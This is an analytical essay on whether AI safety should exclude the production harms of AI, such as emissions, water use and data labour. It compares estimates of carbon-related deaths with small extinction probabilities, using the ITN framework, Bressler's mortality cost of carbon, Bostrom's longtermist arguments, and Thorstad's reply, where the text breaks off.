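# The case for leaving the harms of producing AI out of AI safety

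## How AI's production harms are defined and how causes are ranked

AI safety is a field of research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing harm. It focuses mainly on what those systems do, and above all on the chance that a very capable one could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Making and running AI also causes more ordinary harms. Data centres use electricity and water, chip makers need mined minerals, and companies pay people, often badly, to label and filter training data, some of which is distressing to read.

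Many people in AI safety leave the harms of producing AI out of their field. Four reasons can support that choice: the harms are limited in scale, they are reversible, other movements already deal with them, and the risk of catastrophe is far greater.

### Two kinds of harm

Production harms are the harms of making and running AI, regardless of what the system outputs. One example is the carbon a power plant emits to supply a data centre, which is the same whether the model is writing poems or phishing emails. Behaviour harms come from what an AI system does or what people use it for. For example, a chatbot might give someone working instructions for a dangerous chemical, and running it on clean power would not prevent that harm.

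Researchers define the harms of producing AI in similar but slightly different ways. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines AI production as the design, development and commercialisation of systems before their deployment and, following the scholar Kate Crawford, traces it to natural resources, labour and data. This definition is a little narrow, since a model also uses electricity every time someone sends it a question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes both the development and the operation of AI systems in its category of environmental harm.

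Environmental damage can be either a production harm or a behaviour harm. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) separates the impacts of AI's own life cycle, such as hardware production and data centres' energy use, from environmental damage that comes from applying AI. If an oil company uses a model to find new deposits, the emissions from that oil are a behaviour harm. Harms from data labour, the paid human work of labelling, rating or filtering training data, are production harms even when the work is meant to make the model behave better.

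### Why two fields draw the boundary differently

Production harms have mostly been the concern of AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines much more intelligent than people and the danger of losing control of them. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time, also strongly influenced AI safety. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers concentrated on immediate harms and who bears them.

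These origins go with different ideas of what counts as a failure. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often attribute failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers attribute them to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. If failure means a badly specified objective, a data centre's emissions hardly count as a failure of AI, because a perfectly aligned model would use the same electricity. But low pay for data labour belongs in the field as much as biased output does if the system includes its supply chain.

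The literature mostly follows this split. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) puts AI's energy use and carbon footprint under ethics and defines safety by its focus on existential risk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Climate and environmental inequity came up almost solely in the ethics papers, and the study's list of ethics risks includes the abuse of crowdworkers and data labour. This method would miss a safety paper that mentions emissions in passing, so the result covers only what papers are mainly about. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors from 12 conferences, 83.1% of collaborations also stayed within one field.

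Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast two definitions of the field. On the "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems' development and deployment. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future systems. They think many researchers would agree with the first and act on the second. The first definition covers production harms because it includes harms from development, and they mention environmental harms and harms to data workers as things a safety evaluation might assess.

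### How the ranking works

The case for leaving production harms out draws heavily on cause prioritization, the practice of comparing problems to find where extra money or work does the most good. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) described an early version. GiveWell is a charity evaluator, and its GiveWell Labs project later became the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky proposed asking of each cause what the problem is, what people could do about it and who else is working on it. He wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money for how important and tractable they were.

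He gave no formula. Another post on the GiveWell blog named importance, tractability and crowdedness as the key criteria, and said the most promising causes generally stand out on at least one.

The quantified version dates from late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). Its author was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours took it up, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives three definitions. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem entirely. Solvability, another name for tractability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Each can be written as a ratio. Let D be the number of people or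 dollars added, F the percentage by which they raise total resources, S the percentage of the problem this solves, and G the good that results:

- Scale = G ÷ S
- Solvability = S ÷ F
- Neglectedness = F ÷ D

Multiplying the three ratios makes S and F cancel, because each is on the bottom of one ratio and the top of the next. This leaves G ÷ D, which is the marginal value of work on the problem, meaning the good done by the next person or dollar rather than the average or total. In his 2016 talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt called the factorisation mathematically trivial, but thought it useful because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

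Take two invented problems, with good measured in years of healthy life.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000,000 years | 200,000 years |
| Scale, per 1% solved | 10,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Solvability, share solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Current spending | $100 million | $10 million |
| Neglectedness, increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 10% |
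| Good done by the extra $1 million | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |

An extra million dollars raises spending on problem A by 1%, which solves 0.1% of it and yields 1,000 years. The same amount raises spending on problem B by 10%, which solves 1% of it and yields 2,000 years, so the money does twice as much good there even though B is a fifth of the size of A. 80,000 Hours makes this comparison with logarithmic scores, which people can add instead of multiplying, and a difference of two points stands for a factor of ten. B scores about 1.4 points lower than A on scale and 2 points higher on neglectedness, and the net gain of 0.6 points corresponds to the same factor of two.

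Problem A is still the bigger problem and may well deserve more money in total. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, which is for deciding how much society as a whole should spend on a problem, from marginal priority, which is for an individual or small group choosing where to help next. His example was climate change, which may look very large on the first measure but much less urgent on the second because so many people already work on it. He told his audience to be sceptical of this conclusion because it was so controversial, and he made an exception for anyone with a much better approach than the usual ones.

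The formula can also be derived, which gives some reason to take it seriously. In his 2014 post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt imagined a research problem of unknown difficulty on which people have spent z dollars. Suppose one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, and having the solution a year sooner is worth B. The dollar is then worth kB/z. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability, although he had not set out to reproduce the three factors.

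For a problem that others also fund, he estimated the return on each extra dollar as pB ÷ (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is current annual spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. In his example of nuclear fusion, with $5 billion a year in spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, each extra dollar returns about $22. The guess about difficulty enters the formula through a logarithm, so getting it badly wrong seldom changes the estimate by much more than a factor of ten. This doesn't hold if the problem is insoluble, or if nobody could solve it soon at any plausible price.

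The ranking depends heavily on what goes into the formula. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, which treats effects on the far future as a main concern in present choices. Its scoring table reflects this view by giving a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk the same 14 points for scale as saving a billion years of healthy life each year. The organisation describes such exchange rates as extremely uncertain and invites readers with other values to define scale differently.

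A problem's ranking also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that a motivated person could use this to make a problem look more or less pressing. For example, AI's emissions could count as part of climate change, which has many funders, or as a small, separate problem with few. Critics also dispute how well neglectedness predicts marginal value.

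### The four arguments

The four arguments seldom appear together, and the numbered form is a reconstruction from partial statements by different people.

Bounded scale:

1. Solving a problem can do no more good than removing all the harm it causes.
2. Production harms are bounded, and fall far short of the loss of humanity's future.
3. So ending them entirely would do a limited amount of good.

Reversibility:

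4. A harm that people can later undo is less urgent to prevent than an equally large one that they cannot.
5. People can undo production harms, for instance by removing carbon from the air or by treating and compensating workers. Nobody can undo an existential catastrophe.
6. So preventing the catastrophe is more urgent.

Others' attention:

7. Extra resources do less good where many people already work.
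8. Environmental and labour movements already work on production harms, while few people work on catastrophic AI risk.
9. So extra resources go further on catastrophic AI risk.

Catastrophic stakes:

10. An existential catastrophe would be so bad that a small cut in its probability is worth more than ending any bounded harm.
11. Advanced AI poses a real risk of such a catastrophe.
12. So work that cuts this risk even slightly can do more good than ending production harms altogether.

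Together these are meant to support a joint conclusion:

13. The next unit of resources does more good on catastrophic AI risk than on production harms.

Premise 2 has the clearest published support, at least on the environment. The AISafety.info article *What about the environmental impacts of AI?* calls the impacts small for an individual and moderate for the world as of early 2025, though it predicts that the global impacts will grow. Andy Masley, an effective altruist who writes about data centres, argued in 2026 that people greatly overestimate how much energy a single prompt uses. Neither makes a claim about data workers. Experts disagree even about the environment. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated AI's environmental harm as minor or moderate, and another called it a top risk that no one was likely to tackle in the current political situation.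 The second comment counts against premise 8 as well as premise 2.

Reversibility is the hardest of the four to attribute to anyone. Cotton-Barratt comes close to the general idea in premise 4 when he compares some technologies to dynamite, which gets a miner gold now but permanently destroys other gold. The closest source for premise 5 is *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes catastrophic risks as high-impact, irreversible damage and lists environmental costs separately. It doesn't call the environmental costs reversible, and it notes that they fall partly on future generations.

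The same paper raises a concern similar to the attention argument, that a tax on AI's environmental costs might double count existing green taxes. Premise 7 is standard at 80,000 Hours, and Cotton-Barratt applied it to climate change. Extending it to data labour is a further step, because a large climate movement does not help someone paid to read abusive text.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing that humanity faces today. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who judged replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he also wanted people to confront those urgently. Hinton's comparison included behaviour harms but not production harms.

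The list omits one factor in the formula, solvability. Steps 3 and 12 are about scale and step 9 is about neglectedness. Reversibility has no ratio of its own and has to enter through scale, as a harm that lasts longer, or through timing. Step 13 does not follow without a premise about solvability. If catastrophic risk came out a thousand times ahead on scale and neglectedness combined, but extra work on it were a thousand times less effective at solving the problem, it would have no advantage. So the argument must also assume that catastrophic AI risk is not so hard to reduce that its lead disappears. 80,000 Hours asserts something close to this when it calls such work tractable but neglected. Cotton-Barratt's logarithm offers some general support, provided the problem can be solved at all.

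### Three claims of increasing strength

Step 13, the priority claim, is about the next unit of resources, so it can stop being true as more resources go into a field. Cotton-Barratt made this point about AI safety itself, saying that the first book on superintelligence is a bigger contribution than the 101st.

The stronger specialisation claim is that AI safety groups should work on catastrophic risk and leave production harms to others. It also relies on comparative advantage, the idea that each group should do what it is best at relative to the alternatives. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, Hermione is better than Harry and Ron at everything, but she should do the research and leave the potions to Harry, who is not so bad at them. This works only if Harry makes the potions. Likewise, an AI safety group that leaves data labour to the unions relies on them having the money and access to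 act. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a related worry about clean divisions of labour, which is that problems between the two fields can end up with nobody working on them.

The exclusion claim is that production harms are not AI safety problems and don't belong in the field's definition, reports or standards. Few people on the safety side say this so directly. Häggström found that calls for the other field to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work. Still, a definition or report can leave out production harms without anyone arguing for it, and the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, has dropped environmental impacts from its scope.

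Specialisation justifies exclusion only if a field's boundary should match its priorities, or if a wider boundary would do damage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the claim that boundaries should match priorities. Under their broad definition, work on catastrophic risk loses only its automatic priority, and it still comes first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. Similarly, cardiologists can specialise in the heart without excluding kidneys from medicine. Rejecting the claim seems right, so someone could accept all thirteen steps and the specialisation claim and still count production harms as AI safety problems.

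A better argument for exclusion is that a wider definition of AI safety has drawbacks. Masley gives this some support, though he is writing about politics, not definitions. He argues that public attention is limited, and that a politician who has backed a ban on data centres may already have received credit for acting on AI, which could reduce demand for rules on the models themselves.

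## AI's carbon emissions compared with a small risk of catastrophe

Carbon emissions are the best-quantified harm of producing AI, so they make a good first test of premise 2, the claim that production harms are bounded and fall far short of the loss of humanity's future. Researchers have estimated how much carbon dioxide AI emits and how many people each extra tonne kills. Multiplying the two gives an estimated number of deaths, which can be compared with the expected deaths from a small chance of everyone dying.

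### How much AI emits

VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) points out that technology firms withhold crucial data, so nobody outside these firms can measure AI's emissions directly. Researchers usually start with the electricity that data centres use for all purposes, including file storage, and then estimate AI's share.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). It expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030. It also projects that carbon emissions from all data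 centres will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035.

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, estimates similar electricity use but higher emissions from data centres, at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and 399 million in 2030. It attributes about 20% of data centres' electricity to AI in 2025 and uses a projection of 40% for 2030. If AI's electricity is as carbon-intensive as the rest, AI emitted about 38 million tonnes in 2025 and will emit about 160 million in 2030. These figures cover only electricity, so they leave out emissions from making chips.

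The 2030 figure is probably too high. In both years the UN University's totals work out at about 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which implies that the world's power supply gets no cleaner in five years. The IEA's projection is lower even though it is for 2035. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) puts emissions from AI alone at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, so 38 million is near the low end. The world emitted 41.6 billion tonnes in 2024, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), so AI's share is about 0.08% to 0.19%.

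Estimates of water use vary even more. De Vries-Gao estimates AI's water use in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres. Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of all data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres, and a fifth of that would be 900 billion. Deaths from water use are much harder to estimate than deaths from carbon emissions, because using a litre of water does far more harm in a drought than in a wet region, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

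### Why a tiny cost per prompt does not settle the total

Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, assumes that a single chatbot prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a microwave for one second. Its total carbon emissions are about 0.28 grams, including a share of the emissions from training the model and making the chips. This is roughly 1/150,000 of what the average American emits in a day, or the same as driving a car four feet. A prompt also uses about 2 millilitres of water, most of it at power plants, and the average American's daily water footprint is about 800,000 times as large.

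Masley concludes that nobody needs to limit their chatbot use for the sake of the climate. He also found that Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* overstated a planned Chilean data centre's water use, relative to local residents' use, by a factor of about a thousand because of a mix-up between litres and cubic metres.

Masley's conclusion about personal use looks right, but it has little bearing on premise 2. He writes that total energy is the energy per prompt times the number of prompts. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.28 grams each, a year of prompts emits about 256,000 tonnes, less than 1% of the 38 million tonnes for AI as a whole. Unless the per-prompt figure is badly wrong, nearly all of AI's emissions come from sources other than ChatGPT prompts.

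Some of the rest comes from tasks that use much more energy. A long, high-resolution AI video can take more than 415 watt-hours, about as much as 1,400 chatbot prompts by Masley's estimate. The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. Masley agrees that personal chatbot use is a tiny part of AI's footprint, and his post covers only that use.

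Total energy use can rise even as the energy needed per task falls. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, but data centres' total consumption still rose by 17% in 2025. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University investigation, argues in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) that this is a rebound effect, in which cheaper and more efficient AI leads people to use so much more of it that the overall footprint grows.

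### From tonnes to deaths

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of deaths per tonne. Bressler added a function relating warming to death rates to DICE-2016, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. He used it to estimate how many more people would die between 2020 and 2100 if the world emitted one extra tonne in 2020. His central estimate was 0.000226, or 2.26 deaths per 10,000 tonnes.

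That figure is based on a scenario with 4.1 °C of warming by 2100. With 2.4 °C, it falls to 1.07 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, because in his model each additional bit of warming kills more people when the world is already hot. For the same reason, most of the deaths come late. In the hotter scenario, a million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes 5 deaths in 2046–2050 and 40 in 2096–2100.

The lower figure is probably the better guide today, because Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the IEA's latest outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming. But Bressler counts only deaths related to temperature, leaving out those from infectious disease and war. SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that his estimate could be "a vast underestimate". He also stops counting in 2100, when some of the carbon will still be in the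 air.

On the central figure, emitting 100 million tonnes causes 22,600 deaths, or about 1 in 360,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. A 1-in-360,000 chance of killing everyone would cause the same number of deaths on average. This comparison counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make extinction worse.

The same calculation with current estimates gives:

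| One year's emissions | Million tonnes | Deaths by 2100, at 4.1 °C | Equivalent chance of killing everyone | Deaths by 2100, at 2.4 °C | Equivalent chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2025, from Aczel and colleagues | 38 | 8,600 | 1 in 950,000 | 4,100 | 1 in 2 million |
| AI in 2025, top of de Vries-Gao's range | 80 | 18,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 8,600 | 1 in 960,000 |
| AI in 2030, from Aczel and colleagues | 160 | 36,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 17,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
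| All data centres in 2030, from Aczel and colleagues | 399 | 90,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 43,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

These harms are serious by any ordinary standard. Even ChatGPT's prompts, each of which emits very little carbon by Masley's estimate, add up to an estimated 27 to 58 deaths for each year of use. An industry that killed several thousand people a year in factory fires or chemical leaks would face enormous pressure to stop.

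The expected death toll from AI's emissions is still small next to the risks that worry people in AI safety. A purely illustrative 1% chance that AI causes human extinction over the next 20 years, spread evenly, is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year, or an average of 4.1 million deaths a year. That is more than 100 times the toll of AI's projected emissions in 2030. A 20-year risk of 1 in 10,000 would average 41,000 deaths a year, about the same as those emissions cause in the hotter scenario. So the emissions look small only if the extinction risk is taken fairly seriously, but that risk can be well below 1%.

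### What an extra billion dollars buys

The priority claim is about the next unit of resources, so comparing totals isn't enough. Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions costs $100, which is an assumption and varies a lot between projects. A billion dollars then prevents 10 million tonnes and averts 2,260 deaths, at about $440,000 each. To save as many lives on average, a billion dollars of AI safety spending would have to cut the chance of extinction by 2,260 in 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 3.6 million. In general:

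Break-even cut in risk = (money ÷ cost per tonne) × deaths per tonne ÷ people who would die

AI's total emissions don't appear in this formula. As long as there are 10 million tonnes left to prevent, it makes no difference whether AI emits 38 million or 160 million. It also makes no difference whether the tonnes come from a data centre or a steel plant, so someone who wants to save the most lives by cutting carbon should look for the tonnes that are cheapest to prevent, which may well have nothing to do with AI.

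Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

| Assumption | Deaths averted by $1 billion | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $100 a tonne, 4.1 °C, everyone dies | 2,260 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 2.4 °C of warming | 1,070 | 1 in 7.7 million |
| Bressler's high mortality estimate | 6,780 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| $10 a tonne | 22,600 | 1 in 360,000 |
| $1,000 a tonne | 226 | 1 in 36 million |
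| Climate deaths ten times the central estimate | 22,600 | 1 in 360,000 |
| The AI catastrophe kills one person in ten | 2,260 | 1 in 360,000 |

The harm per tonne affects the comparison most because it could plausibly vary the most. Counting economic damage as well as deaths would change the result less. Adding mortality to the model raised Bressler's estimate of the total damage per tonne from $37 to $258, so deaths make up about 86% of the total.

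Whether safety spending can break even depends on the size of the risk and on how much of that risk the money can remove, which is the solvability factor that the four arguments left out. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, a billion dollars must remove one part in 36,000 of that risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it must remove one part in 360, which is a lot to expect but not absurd.

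Carbon cuts can be the better use of money if several assumptions go against safety spending at once. With carbon cuts at $10 a tonne, Bressler's high estimate, and another factor of ten for the causes of death he left out, a billion dollars spent on carbon cuts averts 678,000 deaths, and the break-even point rises to 1 in 12,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a billion dollars of safety spending would then have to remove nearly a hundredth of that risk. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, it would have to remove more than four-fifths, and carbon cuts would almost certainly be the better use of the money. This combination of assumptions seems unlikely, particularly since cuts at $10 a tonne may run out well before someone has spent a billion dollars on them.

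### Could growth remove the bound?

AI's emissions are small partly because the industry is young. If they kept growing by 50% a year from 38 million tonnes, they would pass the world's current emissions within 18 years. Forecasts have also risen. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes in 2035, and a year later it expected 350 million.

The IEA doesn't expect growth near 50% a year to last. It expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, which means growth of about 25% a year, and thinks shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment have made faster growth before then less likely. It thinks a surprise is more likely after 2030. One of its 2025 scenarios had data centres using about 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. An estimate for the United States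 also suggests more modest growth. Marshall (2025), in *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, reports that a Cornell-led study found the country's data-centre boom could add as much carbon as 5 to 10 million cars a year by the end of the decade. That is about 23 to 46 million tonnes, based on Bressler's figure for car emissions.

Emissions also accumulate, which the yearly figures hide. Twenty years at 160 million tonnes would cause about 720,000 deaths at Bressler's central rate, as many on average as a 1-in-11,000 chance of extinction. (This somewhat overstates the deaths before 2100, since carbon emitted later has less time to do damage by then.)

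Even so, Bressler's totals suggest a rough ceiling on deaths from AI's emissions. In his 4.1 °C scenario, climate change from all sources causes 83 million excess deaths by 2100, about the same as the expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. At 2.4 °C it causes 9 million, equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 900. AI would cause only part of either total, unless it grew so much that it pushed the world beyond 4.1 °C. Growth on that scale would presumably also mean far more capable and widespread AI, which would raise the risk of catastrophe too.

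The harm could exceed this ceiling if warming itself ended civilisation, a possibility Bressler's estimate doesn't include. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should treat AI's emissions as a small contribution to existential risk. If warming had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction and AI were responsible for 0.1% of the warming, AI's contribution would be roughly one in a million. Premise 2 would then be false as stated, because the harm would no longer be bounded, but the priority claim would still hold as long as the direct risk from AI is much larger than one in a million.

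### Measured deaths and guessed probabilities

The climate side of calculations like these is uncertain too. Bressler's numbers are a model's forecast for the rest of the century, and in the hotter scenario they range from −1.71 to 6.78 deaths per 10,000 tonnes. At the bottom of that range an extra tonne saves lives, as it would if milder winters prevented more deaths than hotter summers caused. The common complaint that these calculations compare real, measured harm with made-up probabilities therefore overstates how solid the climate figures are.

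But Bressler's guess has better evidence behind it, because Bressler could draw on many studies of how temperature affects death rates, while nobody has data on how often advanced AI wipes out a civilisation. Carbon projects are also more reliable in their first step, since closing a coal plant usually cuts emissions, while a safety grant might achieve nothing or even help someone build a dangerous system sooner. And no experiment could detect a cut in extinction risk of 1 in 3.6 million, so the people running almost any safety project could claim to have made one.

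The numbers are easier to judge for a whole programme of work. Suppose the risk is 1% and $100 billion of good safety work would remove a tenth of it. Each billion then cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 on average, which is 36 times the break-even point. Someone who thinks the whole $100 billion would cut the risk by less than 1 in 36,000 should prefer to spend the money on carbon. People can argue about that estimate by looking at what safety research has achieved and whether companies use it. The next billion may do less than the average, since the most useful work often gets done first, but it could do much less and still pass the break-even point.

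So the objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't justify ignoring the comparison. For someone who thinks safety work makes any real difference to a non-negligible risk, even large errors in the numbers won't usually change the result.

### Harms that a global total hides

Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. The share was 5% in 2015, according to The Maritime Executive's *UN Details Escalating Water, Land, and CO2 Emission Consequences* (2026). In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres draw on water supplies during long droughts. People in Johor, Malaysia, protested over water in February, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The break-even calculation leaves all of this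 out because it counts only deaths from temperature.

The evidence on these cases is uneven. Ireland's figure covers all data centres, and many of them do little AI work. The UN University also cites Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink, but the data centre there was only planned at the time, so it can't have caused the shortage. Masley argues that data centres look worse locally than they are because they gather many small, efficient computing tasks in one place. Masley says people should compare them with other industries, and that many of them use about as much water as other industrial sites.

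Local harms would have to be as bad as 4,100 to 8,600 deaths a year to double the toll from AI's 2025 emissions. The harms in the Irish, Mexican and Malaysian cases are far smaller, although nobody seems to have added up local harms worldwide.

They might still be a good use of money. Putting a data centre that uses a lot of water in a wetter region could cost very little if the developer decides early enough. Cutting carbon emissions can increase water use. Replacing coal with bioenergy, for example, cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by about 70% on average but raises its water footprint more than thirtyfold.

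Comparing total harms also leaves open whether those harms are distributed fairly. Mir Matin, who co-wrote the UN University report, notes that the people living near data centres are not necessarily the ones using the AI. A company that drains a town's wells may owe that town compensation even if the money would save more lives elsewhere.

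## Bostrom's calculation that existential risk outweighs other harms

The comparison between carbon emissions and extinction counted only people alive today. Premise 10, that a small cut in the probability of an existential catastrophe is worth more than ending any bounded harm, usually depends on also counting everyone who might live later. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in two papers, ten years apart.

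### Where the 100 million lives come from

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose very little of the future compared with extinction, which would lose all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. For a utilitarian who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four."

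The calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) doesn't need space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at any time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom then considered a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

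So a 1-in-100-million cut in risk is worth 100 million lives. That is more than the deaths Bressler's model attributes to climate change by 2100, even in its hotter scenario. To match a billion dollars of carbon cuts, safety spending would now have to cut extinction risk by only 1 in 4.4 trillion, instead of the earlier 1 in 3.6 million.

Bostrom also gave a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which assumes that minds can run on computers throughout the accessible universe. Even with a 1% chance of being right, it makes a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom wrote 10²⁰, apparently a slip that understates his own case.)

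Bostrom drew a rule from these numbers, which he called maxipok. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepted that there are other moral ends. The rule is therefore compatible with a company having obligations to people it has harmed.

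The calculation assumes that lives are usually good, that their value adds up, and that it makes no difference when someone lives or whether they exist yet. It also makes existential risk the main reason to care about carbon emissions. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. If AI's emissions added one in a million to the chance of extinction, as in the earlier illustration, preventing them would be worth 10 billion future lives, far more than the number of deaths from heat.

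### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more general view in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money or which career to choose, the best options are also close to the best for the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away), and that most of their benefit comes then.

They compare $100 spent on different projects. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That is a cut in risk of 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻¹² for each $100. The value of the cut depends on how many people they expect to live in the future:

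| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

The bednet figure is the same in every estimate because it counts only near-term lives. On the restricted estimate, which assumes that nobody ever settles space or creates conscious software, only AI safety does better than bednets, but it is also the project with the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard numbers exist for AI safety.

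Their argument does not rely as heavily as Bostrom's on his view of extinction, which some people reject because they think extinction is no loss to the people who never get to exist. An AI takeover might leave a huge population of people or conscious machines, living well or badly, and many who reject Bostrom's view would still want those lives to go well. Their conclusion is also stronger than Bostrom's, since they argue that people are obliged to choose one of the best options when so much is at stake and the sacrifice is modest and violates nobody's rights.

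Some longtermists criticise maxipok too. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse through authoritarian control. Under maxipok, this government is the better choice, even though a 99% chance of a full-value future is worth more than a guaranteed future at 95% of that value. The rule works only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless. Otherwise, it can also matter which values and institutions become permanent. Someone could try to include the AI industry's labour practices among these, although the paper's examples are world government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space.

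### Thorstad's reply

*High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, grants Bostrom's moral assumptions but questions an empirical one. People who worry about existential risk often think it is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But if the risk stays that high, humanity almost certainly won't last a billion years, even if it survives this century.

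Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

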